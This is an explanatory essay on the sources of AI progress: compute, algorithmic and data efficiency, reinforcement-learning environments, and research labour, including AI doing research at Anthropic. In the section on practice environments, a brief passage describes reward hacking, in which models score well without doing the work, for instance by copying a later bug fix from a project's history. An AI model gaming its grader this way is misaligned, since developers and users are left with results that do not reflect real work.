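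By contrast, the early and modern transformers improve with compute at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. The dozens of refinements that separate a 2023 model from a 2017 one may therefore have mattered very little compared with two large changes, at least in reducing loss.

### Dividing the credit again

If this is right, part of the progress that researchers credited to algorithms also required more compute. A developer might go from an LSTM trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to an early transformer trained with 10<sup>22</sup>, increasing compute by six powers of ten. An LSTM would need 1,300 times the transformer's compute to match it, so effective compute grows by 9.1 powers of ten. Under the usual calculation, six of these come from compute and the other 3.1 from the better design.

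But with the original budget, the new design would have been worth only 14-fold, or 1.1 powers of ten. The other two appear only when the developer has both the transformer and the extra compute. The Shapley value divides them equally:

| Order | Credit to compute (powers of ten) | Credit to the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Design first | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 7.0 | 2.1 |

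The transformer's share falls from 34 to 23 percent. It is still just as important, since LSTMs would have made poor use of all those chips. But once developers had the transformer, they could get larger gains each year by buying more compute, and a formula based on dates would count those gains as new software progress.

The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. The efficiency gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

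Small developers would have gained much less from the same inventions. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the team estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for hardware over ten years of Moore's law. Tadepalli's low figure counts only the part of the algorithmic gain that doesn't depend on scale. It comes from an earlier version of the study, which put the total gain at 6,930-fold, but the latest version gives the same scale-independent gain of 2.6-fold over 11 years, or 9 percent a year.

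Compute can also limit discovery, because an invention that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small trial. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, which leaves no role for better researchers. They call this assumption contestable. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

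Limits on chips, energy or spending could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would not work. A developer with more chips could still get larger gains from methods it already has.

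### How far the small experiments reach

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the headline figure extrapolates their results to about 100,000 times as much compute. Ho called the extrapolation in an earlier version of the study heroic.

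Over that distance, small errors in the exponents cause very large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the ranking of the inventions is much more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

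The LSTM's exponent could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The team accepts that better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, people long thought that a simple optimiser was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until one study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Other research on scaling is mixed. Some studies have found that changing a network's design barely affects how fast its loss falls with compute. But a study on speech found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for text. Transformers' advantage plausibly grows with scale over the range tested, but it is uncertain whether this holds at the scales that matter most.

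The study also stops in 2023 and measures only pretraining efficiency, so it leaves out reasoning models and the tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to their training. Ho points out that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only as compute grows can't explain that improvement. Ho suspects that better data explains it, but the study's experiments did not vary the data.

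### Three rates that measure different things

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the agreement between three estimates of algorithmic progress is a coincidence. The study of 231 models implies that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and the estimate from inference prices is threefold a year. Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models.

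On this reading, the first figure mostly reflects developers scaling up the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The second may include some double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and connecting them all reduces this to 40 percent. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, they might claim a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Anyone who had already counted the new chips' full capacity as growth in compute would be counting that gain twice. Byrnes is guessing here, since Amodei has not published a calculation. The third figure mostly reflects distillation, because small models improve whenever the models they are trained to imitate do.

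Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for them. It also excludes reasoning, the ability to handle long documents, and other advances that Byrnes considers important but hard to express as a saving in compute.

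In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. Seven years later, a small model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for everything else, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below Ho's tenfold. The difference is consistent with gains being smaller for small models, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

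Byrnes then splits the factor of 100 into 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from code that uses the hardware more fully, and 8x from better text. These figures are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total.

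## How much of the credit given to algorithms belongs to better data

The largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown is the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages chosen far more carefully. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on a broader claim by Beren Millidge, who argued in August 2025, from experience in the field, that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

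### The case for data

Millidge argues that the progress compute doesn't explain comes from both algorithms and data, and that calling it all "algorithmic" hides the larger contribution, which is data. On this account, there have been few important algorithmic inventions in recent years, apart from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and better ways of organising the last part of pretraining. New optimisers and refinements to mixtures of experts helped a little. Over the same period, developers moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on text that they had selected, or had people and models write, for the tasks they wanted models to do.

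Millidge's best example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 is far better. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, even with unlimited text of the kind it was trained on. Gains from better data are easy to credit to scale because developers improve data and compute together. Nobody has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of text, but Millidge expects it would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark.

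In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls this the best argument for the position and supports it with a calculation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Ho estimates that software becomes ten times more efficient each year, which would make it about a million times more efficient over that period. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that gain.

The Qwen3 example is weaker than it looks, though, because Qwen3's training set was bigger as well as better, and growth accounting counts extra text as scale. Millidge also compares modern models to a child tutored for one exam since birth. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that. If so, part of the gain from better data comes from a closer match between training and test, and it would shrink or vanish if researchers measured loss on ordinary web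 text instead.

Millidge offered no detailed evidence but proposed training an old and a new design on old data and on new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public data set and one open model recipe, meaning a published set of choices about architecture, optimiser, starting weights and learning rate. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that earned enough votes on Reddit. The newest pair was UltraFineWeb and the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

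Newer data sets draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers filter them more elaborately. After extracting the text and removing duplicates, they may train a small program, called a classifier, to predict which pages will improve a model, and keep only the pages it rates highly.

Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and data sets at five compute budgets, from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. At each budget they varied the size of the model to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All the models used the same tokeniser and could read 2,048 tokens at once. Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than on loss, because some data sets are more predictable than others.

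To convert scores into compute savings, they took the score the older version reached with a given amount of compute and found the smallest amount with which the newer version matched it. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes and report 3.24 times more gain from data. Because savings multiply, a logarithmic scale is fairer, and on that scale the gain from data is about 1.9 times as large as the gain from recipes.

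Their data sets also differ mostly in quality, so the growth in available text since 2019, which matters a great deal to a large developer, has little effect on the result. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText was big enough to supply them without repeats.

The Pile is newer than OpenWebText but scored much worse. It draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings. Patel and Han think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger runs, where OpenWebText would run out, and they accept that other kinds of data would do better on a benchmark for coding or problem-solving. "Better data" here means better for these ten tests. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, also scored below GPT-2's at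 the largest budget, although it reached a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu.

### Why 12 and 3.7 don't make 44

If the two savings were independent, the newest recipe on the newest data should need about 44 times less compute than the oldest recipe on the oldest data (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han measured the joint improvement directly at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. A 44-fold gain would require 1.88-fold a year, which is outside their error margin of 1.49 to 1.65. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall, though they warn that their margins are probably too narrow because they could do only limited tuning of the learning rates.

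They nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. To test this, they trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and data set, using about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per model. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and for each data set explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. The rest is noise and interaction between recipe and data.

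When two gains in test score add up, the equivalent gains in compute need not multiply. Suppose the old recipe on old data scores 30 with one unit of compute, 31 with two, 33 with four and 37 with eight. A new recipe that adds 1 point has the same effect as doubling compute, and new data that adds 3 points is equivalent to quadrupling it. Together they raise the score to 34, which the old recipe and data would reach with about five units of compute, not the eight that multiplying suggests. Scores can rise like this, with each doubling of compute adding more points than the last, near the bottom of a multiple-choice test, where weak models do little better than guess, so this may be what happened here. Gundlach and colleagues found a shortfall of similar size among algorithmic changes. Their total gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

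The shortfall changes how much credit each side gets. Assume that Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other half of the pair held at its 2019 version. The credit for the 15-fold gain then depends on which improvement comes first:

| Order | Saving credited to data | Saving credited to model recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Recipe first | 4.0-fold | 3.7-fold |
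| Shapley value (average on a logarithmic scale) | 7.0-fold | 2.1-fold |

Data gets about 72 percent of the credit on average, compared with 66 percent when the gains are measured separately. But with the 2025 recipe already in place, switching to the 2025 data would have given only a fourfold gain, so the headline twelvefold figure overstates what better data adds to a modern model.

### What changes in larger runs

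The biggest runs in this experiment used about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. Patel and Han give several reasons why data might matter less at the frontier. A small model can learn only a little, so its developer must choose the training data carefully. A large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. If a filter keeps a tenth of a 15-trillion-token collection, a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens must make ten passes over what is left, and the unfiltered text may well be better. Overtraining, which is now standard, makes the shortage worse.

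Other evidence suggests the effect of data persists at somewhat larger scale. Li and colleagues compared data sets in 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results. At 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget, most older web data sets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. A newer data set, DCLM, was credited with a tenfold gain. That is close to the earlier figure of 12, although the baselines differ and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is small by today's standards.

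It is harder to say whether recipes matter more in larger runs. Patel and Han argue that model research mainly made large runs possible, and that compute savings are the wrong way to measure it. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for one another. Researchers have spent much of their time fixing these problems, for example by changing where a network rescales its signals or by rewriting the code that moves numbers around a chip. The problems seldom arise in a run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so experiments at that scale capture almost none of the benefit of solving them. The 1.57-fold yearly gain is well below the roughly threefold gain that most studies of past models find. Patel and Han attribute the gap partly to these fixes and partly to better tokenisers, which they held fixed.

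I think this is the most serious objection because it affects what the result means, not only its size. Someone with the 2019 recipe and a modern cluster might have been unable to finish a frontier run on any data. The experiment is good evidence that data was the larger source of efficiency in small pretraining runs, but it doesn't show that developers could have done without the model research.

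The boundary between data and algorithms is also partly a matter of definition, since the classifier that filters web pages is itself an algorithm. The boundary makes no difference to a forecaster who only wants to know how fast software improves, but it matters to anyone asking whether the gains can continue. Most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and better selection can improve the data only so far when the archive hardly grows.

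### The gap that data might fill

Some readers have tried to infer data's share from the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The inventions examined in the study account for 3,360-fold of the supposed 22,000-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5. An earlier version of the study left a factor of only 3.2. If better data accounted for all of the remainder, it would have contributed very little in 11 years, and Millidge would be wrong.

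The remainder doesn't support that conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues list several possible explanations for it, including data selection, better tokenisers, many small inventions and errors in their own extrapolation. Those errors would be enough by themselves, since the remainder would be 45-fold at one end of their range for the total and nothing at the other. Alex Fogelson, one of the team, wrote in a forum discussion that they do not claim data must make up the gap, and certainly not that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. He was replying to readers who had drawn these conclusions.

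The 3,360 and 22,000 figures are also savings in the compute needed to reach a given loss, while Patel and Han measured test scores. Carefully chosen text can greatly improve a model's answers to science questions but barely improve its predictions of an average web page, so both studies can be right. Over the long run, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction did the most to lower loss, while better data did the most to raise scores on easy tests in small runs between 2019 and 2025.

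### Writing the examples

Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and they note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. The web contains few complete records of people doing skilled work, so developers can't rely on filtering it to get data for reinforcement learning. Instead, they pay for new data or generate it.

One kind of better data comes from experts who write examples. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI for a living, describes a project at Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals for this work. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria that a good answer must meet. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The criteria are the most valuable part. A computer can check whether a program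 works by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write one.

About 30,000 people work through Mercor each week. One feature profiles a woman who was offered copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys.

### Environments for practice

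A reinforcement-learning environment is where a model practises. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI in January 2026, describe it as a set of actions the model can take together with whatever determines their effects. It might be a copy of Excel, or a folder of code with tools for editing it. Each task adds an instruction, such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in those that scored well.

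A training task is useful only if it is neither too hard nor too easy. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At a 2 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73 percent. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it around 70 percent of the time. An environment can be reused for harder tasks, but any one task loses its value as models improve.

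The other difficulty is grading, because models find ways to score well without doing the work, known as reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug, for example, might search the project's later history and copy a programmer's fix. Environment builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Even well-known test sets contain bad tasks. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious faults in 59 percent.

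Developers can also use environments to make synthetic data by keeping the successful attempts and training models to imitate them. This needs only one successful attempt per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs both successes and failures. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

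### Text from other models

Most synthetic data comes more directly from a model. A strong model can write textbook-like explanations, rephrase web pages or work through mathematics problems, and a developer can keep the answers that pass a check. Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. Ho's early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute.

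Part of this saving appears only because researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute, as they did for Minitron 4B. If the compute for both models is counted, the first small model saves nothing, but a developer who trains many models from one teacher can spread the teacher's compute across them.

Ho is also unsure that synthetic data can explain the measured rates. Some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic text, and still found very fast progress. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they list how far it can extend a limited stock of human text among the main questions their experiment leaves open.

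### What developers spend

Prices for made-to-order data vary a great deal:

| What a developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One practice task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A record of a user's actions in an app (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) |
| A full record of a piece of office work (China) | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) |

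The Chinese prices come from 硅星人 and the others mostly from interviews by Barber and Denain, who also found that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites and reuses them for later models.

Nobody publishes reliable totals for spending on data. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature on the industry, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that put it at more than $10 billion for that year, nearly all of it from about five companies. The best-known suppliers took in far less in total, with revenue of around $1 billion each at Scale AI and Surge AI and less than $614 million at Mercor. Either the estimate is too high or it includes a lot of spending beyond these three firms.

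Spending on experts is growing fast. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports from a financial document that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 percent on a year earlier, and that 91 percent of it came from developers of general-purpose models. The clearest figure for spending on environments is for Anthropic, which in 2025 discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Spending on synthetic data is the hardest to isolate because most of it goes to compute.

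Compute still costs far more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion for environments would be about 6 percent of the annual bill, which probably also includes the cost of serving customers. Barber and Denain compare the same $1 billion with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development compute in 2026.

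These shares of spending probably understate data's contribution, by an amount that nobody has measured. Solow used shares of income to infer the importance of inputs, but prices are a poor guide to the importance of data. Much of the data that developers use is web text, which costs little to collect however much it contributes. Developers can also reuse an environment for one model after another, while an hour of chip time can be used only once.

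### Data that someone has to make

Developers pay to buy a practice task and then pay for compute each time they train a model on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates this second cost. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, one training run costs $480 per task. Five uses over the task's lifetime bring the total to $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells tasks and has an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive ones, but the arithmetic also shows how closely this kind of data depends on compute. A developer with few chips couldn't make full use of a large collection of tasks.

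Making the data also takes compute. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Those salaries can't include pay for outside experts, which takes about two thirds of the company's revenue and makes skilled labour the largest single cost. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work is much harder, partly because some experts have a chatbot do the work.

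So when better post-training data improves a model, part of the credit belongs to the compute and the skilled people that produced it.

It may also be expensive to cover every kind of work in this way. In the forum discussion *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, one participant asks what it would cost to cover every major occupation as thoroughly as mathematics and coding are covered now. The cost depends on how far models generalise from the tasks they practise. If they generalise well, a fairly small collection of tasks may be enough, but developers say little about their training data. Millidge takes the need for so many hand-made examples as a sign that current systems lack some general ability to learn.

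This data is quite different from the food orders and bicycle hires that Kai-Fu Lee had in mind, which accumulate without anyone setting out to produce them. Someone has to pay lawyers to write legal problems with expert grading criteria.

Platforms do hold some useful material. Records of how people use software now sell for good prices in China, and the founder of one profitable app company was tempted to sell its records when he saw what DeepSeek and other developers would pay. In the United States, the coding company Cursor can turn its users' activity into training tasks. But buyers want complete sequences of actions, and 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers now test whether a purchase improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

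Chinese developers also buy data from abroad. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Some of those firms also supply environments. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

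## Talent, and whether computing power can replace it

Developers pay outside experts for data, but they rely on their own researchers to decide what to do with it. A researcher proposes a change to the algorithm or the training data, and someone writes the code and runs experiments to test it, usually on a smaller model. The changes that work go into the next release. This process uses both research labour and computing power for experiments, and a developer short of one can sometimes make do with more of the other.

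### Ten times as many researchers

A researcher who thinks hard about an experiment may find a smaller one that answers the same question, or realise that it isn't worth running, while one with plenty of chips can try every option instead. If researchers can easily replace thinking with computing power and vice versa, labour and compute are substitutes. They are complements if every idea needs a large test and nobody can guess the result, in which case most of the extra people a developer hires will have to wait for chips.

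Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cover the whole range with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is research effort, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily a developer can swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use $\sigma$ percent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0 the developer must use them in fixed proportions, like the toy developer's chips and text. (At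 exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.)

Suppose a developer starts with one unit of each input and gives them equal weight. Without any more compute, extra researchers would multiply research effort as follows:

| $\sigma$ | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 32-fold |
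| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Ten times as much of both inputs would give ten times the effort in every row. When the inputs are complements ($\sigma$ below 1), there is a ceiling on what extra researchers can do, but the third row shows that it can be very high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out the same case and also gets about 30-fold. Progress could therefore speed up a great deal before a shortage of compute limited it.

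Research effort then improves the algorithms:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work, which Tadepalli calls "stepping on toes". If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

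### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies responded by buying far more of it per employee. From the size of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

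However, an experiment that was large enough to improve a 2019 model may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the company's latest models. Although each arithmetic operation had become cheaper, the price of an experiment that size had risen faster than wages. The companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if researchers couldn't manage without such experiments. This version gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

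The conflict comes from a choice about what to count, which the data can't settle. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, so their second estimate could be badly wrong. That estimate also has training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why it fits almost perfectly.

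The ratio is doubtful, since Denain and Wu's figure of 10 percent for OpenAI's final training runs leaves nine times as much for everything else. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the first estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) weighted compute and staff by their shares of spending, much as Solow had used income shares. They guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of AI companies' research spending, so its weight is about two thirds. From late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With these weights, compute supplied about three quarters of the growth in research effort. If $\sigma$ is 1, ten times as many researchers would raise effort only 2.2-fold, compared with 4.6-fold for ten times the compute.

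Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of this kind will add little. They would rather see someone assign researchers different compute budgets at random and count the improvements each researcher finds.

### Who is short of people

CSET's survey, covered in its 2023 report *The Main Resource is the Human*, supports the opposite view, since talent was a more common constraint than compute. *Resource Democratization*, a conference paper on the same survey, reports that the more than 500 participants were more concerned about both talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and companies.

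Those answers are now old, since the team collected them in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an archive of the survey's materials. The survey also covered the whole field, in which few people train frontier models. Researchers who can't get thousands of chips tend to choose questions that need only a few, and may then see no shortage. The survey is good evidence that most researchers in 2022 had enough compute for the work they were doing, but much weaker evidence about what limits OpenAI or Anthropic today.

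More recent evidence comes from pay at frontier AI companies. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. The richest companies pay a few leading researchers far more, and often hire them away from one another.

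High pay shows that good researchers are valuable, but they can be valuable because compute is scarce. If two thirds of research spending goes to compute and the rest to salaries, a company spends $700,000 a year on compute for each $350,000 salary. A researcher who could get the same results with half the compute would save the company $350,000 a year, as much as their salary. A company should therefore pay more for good judgement when each researcher directs more chips.

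Researchers also move towards the companies and countries with the most chips. Ho says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and guesses that pay is part of the reason. People also leave universities, which have little compute, for companies that have a lot. Some researchers move the other way, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Notable models are concentrated in two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, though this count can't separate the contribution of people from that of chips.

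### Where the chips go

Only a small share of compute spending goes to final training runs, which supports the case for compute as the more important input. The share is small even at MiniMax and Z.ai, which according to Ho together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. Both companies could read published papers and study their rivals' models, so copying ideas evidently doesn't remove the need to test them. The value of some ideas also becomes clear only at large scale, where a company with few chips can't test them.

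The history of the field seems to fit. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But these companies probably also had the best researchers, so the record doesn't show that compute alone would have been enough.

Once someone has made a discovery, other people can often reproduce it with far fewer resources. A small group of academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute. Talent seems to replace compute more easily when researchers already know that an idea works, because they can skip many of the failed experiments.

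### When chips can do the research

All of this assumes that only people do research. Once an AI system can do a researcher's work, a developer can also get research labour by running more copies of it. Whitfill and Wu write the total as

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute that the developer uses to run AI systems, and $c$ is the compute needed for one AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency. Better algorithms raise $A$, so the same chips can run more AI researchers.

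Developers also need compute for experiments and training, so it then has three uses in AI development. Cunningham and colleagues treat each use as a separate possible bottleneck, along with human labour for any part of the research that AI can't do.

Experiments and AI systems that do research compete for the same chips. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers moves half of its experiment compute to running AI systems that do the work of another 9,000. The effect depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort rises to 4.1 times its previous level if $\sigma$ is 2.58. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it falls by about 5 percent, because the larger team has half as many chips for experiments.

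Developers still seem to use most of their research compute for work that isn't AI-driven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026.

The best public estimate of how much research AI already does also comes from Anthropic, which published it with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its AI model, Claude, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate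 Claude grader rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

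A company's own model did the grading, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also doesn't measure speed. If the tasks Claude led used to take 26 percent of staff time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, the same people would do only 1.35 times as much work. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, since people still have to supervise.

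METR tried to measure speed more directly, using about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. Its main estimate, reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

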